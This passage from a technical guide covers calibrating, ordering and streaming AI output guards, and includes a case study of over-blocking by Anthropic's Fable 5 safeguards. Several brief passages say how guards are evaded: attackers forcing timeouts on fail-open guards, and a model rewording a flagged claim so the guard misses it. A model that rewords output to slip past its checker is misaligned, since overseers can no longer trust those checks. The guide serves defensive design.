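The ratio of all false blocks to all correct ones can look acceptable even when the threshold is too low. The weapons classifier blocks about 11 good drafts for each bad one. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 2 more bad drafts and block 1,500 more good ones. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block, the change isn't worth making, because it would block 750 more good drafts for each extra bad one. The overall ratio would still be well below 99, at 2,500/97, or about 26.

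### Checking whether a score is a probability

The cost rule requires a probability, but many guards' scores are not probabilities, even though they run from 0 to 1. A score is calibrated if 1% of the drafts that score 0.01 are bad, 20% of those that score 0.20 are bad, and so on. In Anthropic's tests, calibrating a guard had a less strict meaning, which was choosing the threshold that blocked 0.1% of ordinary traffic. That method works with any score that ranks drafts sensibly, but it doesn't take the costs into account.

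Scores are often too high because builders train classifiers on far more bad examples than live traffic contains. The correction uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

true odds = odds from the score × (odds of a bad draft in live traffic / odds in training)

If half the training examples were bad, the training odds of a bad draft were 1. A score of 0.99 gives odds of 99. If 1 in 10,000 live drafts is bad, the live odds are 1/9,999, so the true odds for a draft with that score are 99/9,999, a probability of about 1%. An operator who wants to block drafts with at least a 1% chance of being bad would therefore have to set this classifier's threshold at 0.99. The correction assumes that bad drafts in live traffic resemble those in training, which may not hold when attackers try to disguise them.

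To check calibration directly, the operator has people label a sample of drafts, groups the drafts by score, and compares each group's average score with the share that were bad. A bank might find something like this (the figures are invented):

| Range of scores | Drafts labelled | Average score | Share that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 3% |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 11% |
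| 0.10 to 0.50 | 500 | 0.25 | 38% |
| 0.50 to 1 | 200 | 0.80 | 85% |

These scores understate the chance that a draft is bad. With a threshold of 0.01, the bank would release drafts that have nearly a 3% chance of being bad. It needs to label drafts that score below 0.005 to find the score at which the true rate of bad drafts falls to 1%.

The sample should be large and concentrate on scores near the likely threshold. If the true rate is 1%, a group of 1,000 drafts will usually contain between 5 and 16 bad ones, so the estimate could be off by half. The expected calibration error, a common summary figure, averages the gap between score and outcome over all drafts. Because most drafts score near zero, this average can be very low even when the scores near the threshold are badly wrong.

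Once the bank has labels, it can fit a curve that converts each raw score into the observed rate. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps. Neither method reorders the drafts, so the guard doesn't get better at telling good drafts from bad ones.

Bedrock's grounding score runs the other way, with high scores for well-supported drafts. If it were a calibrated probability, the example threshold of 0.7 would block any draft with more than a 30% chance of being ungrounded, which is right when a miss is a little over twice as bad as a false block. If a miss were 99 times as bad, the right threshold would be 0.99, the highest AWS allows. AWS doesn't present the score as a probability, so an operator should check that it is calibrated before choosing a threshold this way. For that check, the operator can change the action setting from BLOCK to NONE,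 which releases every draft but still returns the check's findings, and then label drafts from the whole range of scores.

### What conformal and selective methods can promise

Conformal prediction can guarantee a limit on the miss rate even if the scores aren't calibrated. Suppose the bank collects 99 bad drafts and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of their scores. If the next bad draft comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The guard misses it only if it ranks among the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%. In general, for a miss rate of α and n bad drafts, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down. With fewer than 19 bad drafts, k is zero for a 5% target, and the guard can guarantee that target only by blocking everything.

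The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 drafts that the bank might have collected. The true miss rate for a particular set could be higher, and for about one set in twenty it would exceed 9%. The guarantee applies to all bad drafts together, so the guard could still miss most of those in one language. It also puts no limit on false blocks, and a weak guard may have to block half the traffic to achieve the 5% average. Most importantly, the guarantee fails if future bad drafts differ from the collected ones, which happens when an attacker deliberately looks for drafts that score low.

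In selective prediction, the system declines to answer when its confidence is low. The operator tracks the share of drafts the system delivers (the coverage) and the share of delivered drafts that are wrong (the risk). In the grounding case, coverage is 87% and risk is 1.7%. To promise a maximum risk, the operator fixes a threshold and then has people label a fresh random sample of the delivered drafts. If none of the n sampled drafts is wrong, the operator can be 95% confident that the true risk is below about 3/n.

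A sample of 300 drafts with no bad ones would support a claim that the risk is below 1%, and collecting that many is feasible for a grounding check. The weapons classifier leaves a risk of 0.0005%, and confirming that would take about 600,000 labelled drafts with no bad ones. For rules that the model rarely breaks, operators have to rely on attacks by testers, and the results depend on the testers' skill.

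### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately set a low blocking threshold for Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026, and has explained why. Classifiers look for dangerous requests and replies in cybersecurity and biology, and when they block something, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic gave the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

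Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin catches more harmful requests and gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that makes a request look slightly safer may only get requests in the margin through, while the dangerous ones stay blocked.

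In a later post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
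| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow, though the margin will catch some |

Anthropic doesn't count a blocked request from a professional penetration tester as a false positive, even if the tester has a client's permission and the work is legitimate, because the classifier is supposed to block that request. An auditor who counted all blocked legitimate work as false positives would get a higher rate from the same logs.

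Anthropic's reasoning fits the cost rule. It considers a miss potentially catastrophic, while a false block loses the user only the difference between two models' answers. But Anthropic hasn't quantified either harm or published the resulting error rates, so outsiders can't judge whether the margin is the right size.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-block rate, and it averages over people doing very different work. Digital Applied (2026) cites a much higher rate from the system card, the test report that Anthropic published with the model. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and fell back to the weaker model. Biologists would have been blocked even more often, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost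 all biology queries blocked.

### The August 2026 biology update

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a broad block let the company release the model weeks or months sooner than if it had refined the classifier first. Harmful and useful work in biology can also look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against.

In the weeks before the 7 August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users should notice this most in everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stay blocked, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is still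 not usable for professional biology research.

An 85% drop could come from a higher threshold, a better classifier or a narrower policy. These have very different effects on safety. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 harmless biology questions and 1,000 dangerous ones (the figures are again invented):

| | Harmless questions blocked | Dangerous questions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, low threshold | 8,000 | 990 |
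| Old classifier, higher threshold | 1,200 | 900 |
| Retrained classifier | 1,200 | 990 |

Raising the threshold and narrowing the policy both cut false blocks by 85%, but raising the threshold lets through ten times as many dangerous questions. A narrower policy is harder to assess because it changes which questions count as dangerous. The only fair test is to run the old and new versions on the same questions with the same labels, and report misses as well as false blocks.

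Anthropic reports a new policy and a classifier that is better at telling harmless queries from dual-use ones. It checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate from before or after the change. The retraining makes a real improvement likely, but the 85% figure alone is not evidence of one.

### Complaints about over-blocking

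Complaints began soon after the launch. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged in The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that the safeguards were too stringent. Security researchers objected that simple tasks such as analysing code set off the filters every time, according to Developpez.com's *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*. The problem got worse for some programmers at the end of June, when Anthropic added another cyber classifier that it said would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

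In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. He could have applied for an exemption, but that meant showing identity documents, waiting several business days and giving up data retention protections, with no guarantee of approval. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it.

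Part of his complaint is that he was blocked from fixing a flaw that had already been identified. Anthropic classes that work as benign, so by its own standard the block was a mistake, and a better classifier should prevent it. He also wants to test whether published attack code would work against his services. That is close to developing exploits, which Anthropic means to block for anyone it hasn't verified, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't change that.

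He also argues that criminals will simply use models without safeguards. If so, the block prevents little harm, a miss matters less than Anthropic supposes, and the threshold should be higher. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it tries to block vulnerability finding only where other widely available models couldn't do the same. They then disagree about how far Fable 5 is ahead of the models criminals can get. That gap will probably shrink as open models improve, so a margin that was right in June could be too wide a year later.

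Other commentators accepted the trade-off. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the filters as quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but Anthropic as consistent with its principles. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that the realistic alternative to being sent to the weaker model 5% of the time was having only the weaker model. He still wants Anthropic to reduce the rate to 1% and then 0.1%, because the vast majority of requests are not malicious. His argument supports releasing Fable 5 with a wide margin, but doesn't establish how wide it should be.

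### Changes in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic changed the settings again with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. According to the system card, Anthropic chose a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, yet the safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Moving the threshold alone can't both widen the margin and reduce false positives, so the classifier must have improved or the policy must have narrowed. Anthropic's decision to let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code is evidence that the policy narrowed. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

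The remaining loss in performance was measurable because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench in Anthropic's own results, and that a footnote attributes the gap to the cyber safeguards. The blog describes the affected tasks as unrelated to cybersecurity. An operator can make the same comparison by running a set of ordinary tasks with the guard on and then off.

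Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic described its safeguards as equally strong as the previous model's. If the safeguards are equally strong, most of the requests that no longer trigger a block must have been harmless. The margin remains, though. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, still warns that the safeguards send many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable models, and directs affected professionals to verification programs. The 55% and the earlier 85% can't be combined into one figure, because the 85% covers only biology and the two tests started from different models.

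The same model can run with different versions of its classifier on different services. On its help page, Anthropic dates the biology update to 6 August for its own apps and platform and says that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds will get it later. For a time, the same question to Fable 5 could therefore be blocked on one service but not on another. An auditor who measures false blocks should record the date, the service and, where the provider discloses it, the classifier version.

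## Ordering the checks and handling text as it streams

A threshold determines the error rates of one check, but most applications run several. A bank might search each draft for card numbers, compare its claims with the fee list, and classify it for investment advice, and any of these checks can block the draft. Customers experience the combined errors and delay of all the checks, so the bank has to choose the thresholds together.

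### Series and parallel

Exact rules usually run first because they take milliseconds and the log records which rule a draft broke. Mintlify estimates that in NeMo Guardrails, masking personal data adds 10 to 50 milliseconds, a specialised safety model adds 50 to 100, and having the main model judge its own draft adds 200 to 500. Another check roughly triples the response time because it generates two more answers to the same question, then blocks the draft if they disagree with it.

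Using the middle of each range, masking takes 30 milliseconds, the safety model takes 75 and the self-check takes 350, for a total of 455 milliseconds if they run one after another. If the application masks the draft first and then runs the other two checks at the same time, the total is 30 + 350 = 380 milliseconds. Masking has to finish first because it changes the text, and the other checks should read the version that the user will get.

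Running checks in series can save compute, because once one check blocks a draft, the rest don't have to run. The saving is tiny when nearly every draft is good. If the first check blocks 0.1% of drafts, the next one still has to run on the other 99.9%.

### How the errors combine

Suppose the bank's three guards have false-block rates of 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%. If their errors are independent, a good draft passes all three with probability 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.999 ≈ 98.4%, so together they block about 1.6% of good drafts. If the guards tend to block the same good drafts, the total is lower, but it is still at least 1%, the highest of the three rates. Each new guard can therefore raise the total by as much as its own false-block rate.

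For misses, the overlap matters much more. For two guards that look for the same fault,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two guards each miss 10% of bad drafts and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. If they always miss the same drafts, both miss 10%, and the second guard adds nothing. The builder can measure the overlap by running both on a set of bad drafts. Out of 1,000, each guard would miss 100, and if their errors were independent, both would miss about 10 of the same drafts. If both miss 60 of the same drafts, the pair misses 6%.

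Guards that read the same text are unlikely to miss independently, because a well-disguised draft tends to be hard for all of them. Cunningham and colleagues inferred that the mistakes of Anthropic's probe, which reads activations, overlap less with a text classifier's. They based this on how similarly the classifiers ranked human attackers' exchanges, not on joint misses, but it suggests that a second guard should be of a different kind from the first. If the first guard misses 10% of bad drafts, a second that misses 15% independently leaves 1.5% uncaught, while one that misses 10% but shares half of the first guard's misses leaves 5%.

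### The cascade

In a cascade, a check that uses little compute runs on every draft, and a more compute-intensive one runs only on the drafts the first check flags. Most drafts pass the first check and skip the second, which saves far more compute than a chain of vetoes. But a bad draft that passes the first check goes straight to the user, so that check needs a low threshold for flagging. A low threshold is acceptable because flagged drafts go to the second check instead of being refused immediately.

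Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade of two text classifiers, the first using about a third as much compute as the second. They set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic on to the second. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average is 1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, so reducing the average further meant finding a first stage that used less compute.

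The production system, which the team described in January 2026, uses a probe on Claude's activations for this, at almost no cost. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

As with the probe alone, a positive score suggests harm. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the classifier outweighs the probe. If the classifier gives 1 instead, the final score is 1.1 + 0.45 = 1.55.

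The team ran this system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so more than 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated would still have reached the user.

| System | Relative compute | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
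| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The drop from 150 to 27.8 comes more from better components than from the cascade. An updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut compute to a third, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The drop from 27.8 to 3.5 comes mainly from the probe.

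Nothing suggests that the compute savings weakened security. Testers found one serious failure in the production system in about 198,000 queries, the lowest rate of the four systems. But at the two-stage system's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time by chance. The result is therefore poor evidence that the production system is safer than the two-stage one, though the figures are good evidence that it uses less compute.

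Anthropic has since used the same design for cybersecurity. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes what it flags to a trained language model. The decision combines the results from both. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the checks also cover files, search results and anything else Claude reads. A document that the user didn't write can therefore trigger a block.

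### Releasing text while the model writes

Most chatbots display a reply as the model writes it, a practice called streaming. At 60 tokens a second, close to the 52.8 reported for Claude Opus 5, a 600-token reply takes 10 seconds. An application that checks the complete draft, as GOV.UK Chat does, makes the user wait that long before any text appears.

The alternative is to check the reply in blocks. A 50-token block takes 0.83 seconds to fill. After the first block appears, the user will hardly notice the waits, because the model writes much faster than people read. But if a later block fails its check, the blocks already released stay visible.

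Suppose a guard takes 0.1 seconds per check and the reply breaks a rule at token 290:

| Method | Wait for the first text | What the user has seen when the guard stops the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole reply, then show it | 10.1 s | Nothing |
| Check each 50-token block, then show it | 0.9 s | Tokens 1 to 250 |
| Check each 200-token block, then show it | 3.4 s | Tokens 1 to 200 |
| Show each 200-token block, then check it | 3.3 s | Tokens 1 to 400, including the fault |
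| Show every token at once and check in the background | Almost none | The fault and perhaps 250 tokens more |

The fourth row is the default in NeMo Guardrails once a builder turns on streaming for output checks. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* explains that the "stream_first" setting sends each block of text to the user before the checks run. If a check then rejects the text, the stream ends with an error. The toolkit fills each block before sending it with or without this setting, so the default saves only the guard's running time. Here it saves a tenth of a second and shows the user up to 200 tokens that no guard has read. Mintlify's page on the same toolkit states that the user never sees the unsafe original. That is true of complete replies but not of streaming with this default, so an auditor should check the setting.

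Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has the safer default of buffering text, checking it and releasing it in blocks. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes an optional Asynchronous Filter that sends each token immediately, with a guarantee that any alarm will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 250 tokens, or four seconds of writing. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the alarm covers 991 characters that the service had already sent. Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous option for uses such as internal development tools. It also warns that its copyright protection for customers might not apply to text flagged late.

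Amazon's Bedrock offers the same choice, again with checking first as the default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* adds that the asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information. A bank that relies on masking to hide account numbers would lose that protection if it switched to this mode for speed.

### Choosing the size of a block

Small blocks reach the user sooner. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which documents a gateway between applications and models, notes that smaller buffers also allow quicker rejection but require more guard calls, and gives 50 tokens as an example. A 600-token reply needs 12 calls at that size and 3 at NVIDIA's default of 200. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, agents on Bedrock apply the guard every 50 characters by default, or about every ten words.

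A guard may misjudge ten words if it reads them without the surrounding text. NeMo Guardrails therefore gives the guard the last 50 tokens of the previous block along with each new one. With the default settings, the guard reads tokens 1 to 200, then 151 to 400, then 351 to 600. This overlap helps when a sentence crosses a boundary, but the guard can still miss a connection between passages that are further apart. If the bank's model describes Fund B at token 100 and writes "that is the one to buy" at token 380, the guard never checks the two together.

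Sending the guard everything written so far solves this but takes more compute. With 50-token blocks, a guard that rereads the reply each time processes 50 + 100 + … + 600 = 3,900 tokens to check a 600-token reply. A guard can avoid most of the repeated work by storing its earlier calculations, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

Overlapping the blocks doesn't stop part of a card number from being shown when the number crosses a boundary. The first block may end with eight of the card's sixteen digits, which match no pattern, so the application releases them. The next check detects the full number, but half of it is already on the screen. The application can prevent this by holding back any digits at the end of a block until the next block arrives.

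Each extra check also adds a chance of wrongly blocking a good reply. If a guard wrongly stops 0.1% of chunks, and these errors are independent, a good reply of 12 chunks has a 1.2% chance of being cut short. The operator should therefore calibrate the threshold on complete replies, counting a reply as blocked if any chunk triggers the guard.

### Guards that check every token

The streaming version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classifies each token as it arrives and doesn't reread earlier ones, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the reply. Because it classifies every token, a single error could stop a good reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a simple remedy, flagging a reply only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. If a guard wrongly flagged 0.1% of tokens at random, it would stop 45% of good 600-token replies if one flag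 were enough, but only 0.06% if it needed two in a row. Real errors cluster because neighbouring tokens share almost all their context, so the real benefit will be smaller.

Judging text before it is complete is somewhat less accurate. The streaming version's F1 averaged about two points lower than that of the version that checks complete replies. For the 8-billion-parameter model on English replies, it fell from 83.9 to 81.1. Alibaba's researchers also asked people to mark the sentence where each of 813 unsafe replies first became unsafe, and the guard's first flag fell in that sentence in about 86% of cases. The task was harder when the text included the model's informal reasoning before its answer. On 569 such samples, the guard flagged the problem within 128 tokens, or about two seconds of writing, in 66.8% of cases.

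Sometimes harm builds up over a reply, so no single token marks where it starts. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a request for ways to ridicule someone's weight in kind-sounding language. The guard's risk score rises with each suggestion and first exceeds 0.5 at token 105 of 236, on a formatting mark. The guard withholds that token and everything after it, including six more suggestions, but the first four have already reached the user. A check on the complete reply could have withheld all ten. On a harmless 424-token discussion, the guard's score never rose above 0.0036.

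### Withdrawing text after showing it

Some applications delete text after showing it. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, describes asking the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot about the significance of Tiananmen Square. The app began to type out information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and displayed a stock refusal. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports a similar case with a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but the whole answer disappeared when the app reached "Liu", the start of the name of the imprisoned Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo.

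A model can't delete text from a user's screen, so these deletions must come from separate code, which makes them an external control. Meyer also found that a small DeepSeek model running on a laptop would discuss Tiananmen Square. This fits the same explanation but is weaker evidence, because the app used a different model.

These are cases of political censorship, but the mechanism would work the same way for any rule. Its main limitation is that the user has already seen the text and may have copied it. The deletion also draws attention to what the operator wanted to hide. Withdrawal is nearly useless against someone who wants dangerous instructions, because they can record the screen. It makes more sense for correcting errors. If a bank's grounding check finds an invented fee two seconds late, most customers would be glad to see it replaced with the correct one.

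Microsoft advises applications that use its Asynchronous Filter to redact flagged text in this way. The operator has to write the redaction code, because the service only sends a signal identifying which text was flagged. Without that code, the stream stops but the flagged text stays on the screen.

### Rules that need the whole reply

A rule suits streaming if later text can't change the verdict. A draft that contains another customer's account number has broken the rule whatever follows, so the guard can stop it at once. But Bedrock's relevance check passes a response if any chunk is relevant, so it can't mark a streamed answer as irrelevant until the last chunk arrives. AWS warns that the user may have received the whole answer by then.

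Grounding checks fall in between. They need at least the full sentence containing a claim, and sometimes the next one. "Transfers are free" contradicts the bank's fee list on its own, but not if the model then writes "as long as they are domestic". Ending blocks at sentence or paragraph breaks prevents some of these errors. A wrong figure in an answer about fees or eligibility could cost the customer money, so the bank would do better to buffer those replies in full and keep them short. A 150-token answer takes only 2.5 seconds to write.

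An application can buffer a streamed response by collecting it on its own server and displaying it once it passes the checks. This matters on Azure, where the groundedness filter works only on streamed responses, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*.

### When a guard gives no verdict

Guards can crash, time out or return text that the application can't interpret. When that happens, the application can release the draft unchecked (fail open) or withhold it (fail closed). Azure fails open. If the content filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and returns the usual success code. The only sign is an error message inside the filter results, which Microsoft advises developers to check for. An application that doesn't check will treat the unfiltered text as if it had passed. The NeMo Guardrails code that counts a missing verdict as permission also fails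 open.

The cost rule for thresholds also applies to a draft that has no verdict. The probability that the draft is bad is then the share of all drafts that are bad. At the bank, 5% of drafts contain an unsupported claim and blocking is the better choice above a probability of 1%, so an unchecked draft should not go out. For a rule that the model breaks once in 10,000 drafts, the same costs would favour releasing the draft unchecked.

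That reasoning assumes that failures are random, but an attacker may be able to cause them. If very long replies make the guard time out and the application fails open, an attacker can bypass the guard by asking for a very long reply. The check for any rule that people have a motive to break should therefore fail closed, however rarely ordinary users break it, while a check on tone can fail open.

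An application that fails closed blocks a draft whenever any guard fails to answer. If three guards each answer 99.9% of the time and fail independently, about 0.3% of drafts will lack at least one verdict, which is three times a false-block target of 0.1%. The application can reduce that share by setting a time limit, retrying once, and then calling a backup guard. With streamed text, it should hold the next block while it waits.

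A cascade needs a separate plan for when its second stage fails. If the second-stage classifier in Anthropic's production system went down and the system refused everything the probe escalated, refusals would rise from 0.05% to 5.5% of traffic. But the probe's score would still be available, and the probe alone nearly matched the larger classifier when its threshold was set for 0.1% refusals. Switching to that higher threshold during an outage would keep most of the protection and roughly double refusals.

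The log should record "no verdict" as a third outcome, separate from "block" and "pass". Otherwise an hour's outage will look like a surge of false blocks if the application fails closed, or like an hour with unusually few bad drafts if it fails open.

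## Deciding what the user receives after a block

The simplest refusal logic sends the same apology after every block, but what the user needs depends on why the draft was blocked. Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant about fees. If the draft contained a claim that the sources don't support, the customer needs the right figure. If it broke a rule, the customer needs an explanation of what the assistant can do. If a check failed to return a result, the customer needs another attempt in a minute.

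### Wording a fixed refusal

A fixed refusal, which the operator writes in advance, adds no delay and can't introduce a new error. It also makes a guard's blocks easier to identify in the logs. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) counts a guard's blocks by searching for the exact text of its refusal, which separates them from refusals that the model wrote. In one test, the guard blocked 28 attacks and the model refused another 34 that the guard had passed. Counting all 62 refusals as the guard's would have more than doubled its apparent contribution.

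Users dislike flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assigned 480 people in the US harmless or malicious motives for requests, then had them rate replies. A bare "I can't answer that" was rated lowest. Giving a reason or offering related information helped somewhat. The best-liked alternative to a full answer was general information without usable detail, which lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Participants liked full answers most even when their assigned motive was malicious, so such ratings can help an operator decide how to refuse, but not which requests to refuse.

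The best-liked style in the study was a vague answer with no statement of refusal, so the user may not realise anything is missing. A bank can be more open by explaining how two funds differ and saying that it can't recommend one. That is closer to the study's "redirection" style, which rated better than a flat refusal but worse than the vague answer. The lower rating seems worth accepting, because the customer then knows to look for advice elsewhere.

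The wording also determines who appears to be at fault. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason and 6% cited the provider's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those released by early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. Even when the request was about suicide or self-harm, around 40% of refusals described it as wrong.

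An operator shouldn't copy this style. When the model rarely breaks a rule, most blocks are mistakes, as with the weapons classifier, so a message that calls the request harmful would mostly accuse innocent people. A message like "This assistant can't recommend investments" describes a limit of the service, which is accurate whether or not the block was right.

### When the sources do not answer

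If a draft fails a grounding check, the application can tell the user that it found no answer, but it has to word this carefully. The failure shows only that the draft went beyond the retrieved passages, and the bank may well have a student discount on a page that the search missed. "We have no student discount" would be a new unsupported claim, whereas "I couldn't find a student discount in our fee list" is true. The application can also include any claims that passed, such as the $10 monthly fee.

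In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested refusals of this kind on 599 people. Each participant rated 18 replies, which included correct answers, deliberately false ones and, for most participants, refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones.

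Giving a short reason for a refusal, such as not finding enough relevant information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when 2 of the 18 replies were refusals. When 4 were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Refusing some questions didn't lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate. People with a strong preference for definite answers gave lower ratings to systems that refused questions, and were worse at telling false answers from correct ones.

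The participants hadn't chosen the questions and lost nothing if an answer was wrong. A customer who relied on an invented discount would probably have preferred a refusal. An operator who adjusted the refusal logic to maximise satisfaction scores could replace refusals with confident errors. Giving reasons for a refusal is still worthwhile, but it can't make up for a guard that blocks too often.

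### Removing or rewriting the unsupported part

When most of a draft is sound, the application can repair it. Microsoft announced Azure's rewriting feature, called correction, in katelynrothney's *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (2024). Customers had asked what they could do with an unsupported claim besides block it. Cutting text can leave the rest incoherent.

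Azure's groundedness check first marks the sentences that the source doesn't support. Each one triggers a new request to a language model, which compares the sentence with the source. If the source contains related content, the model rewrites the sentence to match it. If not, the service may delete the sentence. The user sees only the corrected text.

This feature can make a wrong correction when the source is outdated, as with the interest rate, or irrelevant. In one of Microsoft's examples, the draft calls a patient Kevin, the source calls her Jane, and the service changes the draft to Jane. But if the application had retrieved another patient's file, the name Kevin might have been the only sign of the mix-up, and the correction would have removed it. Microsoft still labels the feature a preview, and the underlying check supports only English.

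Deleting an unsupported claim can leave a draft that doesn't answer the question. Removing the invented student waiver from the bank's draft leaves three supported claims, but they don't answer a customer who asked whether students pay the monthly fee. Deletion can also make a true passage false. Suppose a draft reads "Transfers are free. This applies only to domestic transfers." If the check wrongly marks the second sentence as unsupported and the service deletes it, the bank has promised free international transfers. The application should therefore run the grounding and relevance checks again on the repaired draft.

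### Generating another draft

The application can also discard the draft and ask the model for a new one. Suppose 20% of drafts are bad, and the guard misses 30% of those and blocks 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 first drafts, 20 are bad and the guard passes 6 of them. It also passes 72 of the 80 good drafts, which leaves 22 requests without an answer. If each new draft has the same chance of being bad, whatever happened to the last one, retrying gives these results:

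| Refusal logic | Good answers | Bad answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft only | 72 | 6 | 22 |
| One retry after a block | 87.8 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Retry until a draft passes | 92.3 | 7.7 | 0 |

The last row follows from the first, because 78 of every 100 drafts pass and 6 of those are bad, and 6/78 = 7.7%. In every row, 7.7% of delivered answers are bad. Retrying gives more users an answer without changing that percentage, so if it is acceptable on the first attempt, it is acceptable on the second. But an operator who reports only this percentage will not notice that more users are receiving bad answers.

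The assumption that drafts are independent is optimistic, since some questions are harder than others. At the opposite extreme, the bank's documents contain no answer to 20 of the 100 questions, so every draft for those is bad and every draft for the other 80 is good. The first attempt gives the same result as before, but the 22 blocked requests are now 14 unanswerable questions and 8 answerable ones. If the guard judges each new wording afresh, one retry delivers an average of 4.2 bad answers and 7.2 good ones, so 37% of its answers are bad. Retrying until something passes would eventually give a bad answer to all 20 unanswerable questions.

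Real traffic will fall between these extremes. The bank can find out where by labelling a sample of answers that passed on the second attempt and comparing their error rate with that of answers that passed on the first. If the second-attempt error rate is much higher, the application should stop after one retry, or not retry at all.

Showing the model the guard's objection changes the odds again. If the model reads that the fee list doesn't mention a student waiver, it may leave the waiver out, or it may reword the claim so that the guard doesn't recognise it. Suppose the objection cuts the share of bad drafts from 20% to 10%, but the guard now misses 60% of the bad ones instead of 30%. Out of 100 new drafts, 81 good ones would pass instead of 72, but the number of bad ones that pass would stay at 6. Better drafts therefore don't guarantee fewer bad answers. Using a different kind of guard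 for the second draft would help, because the model has had no chance to adapt to it.

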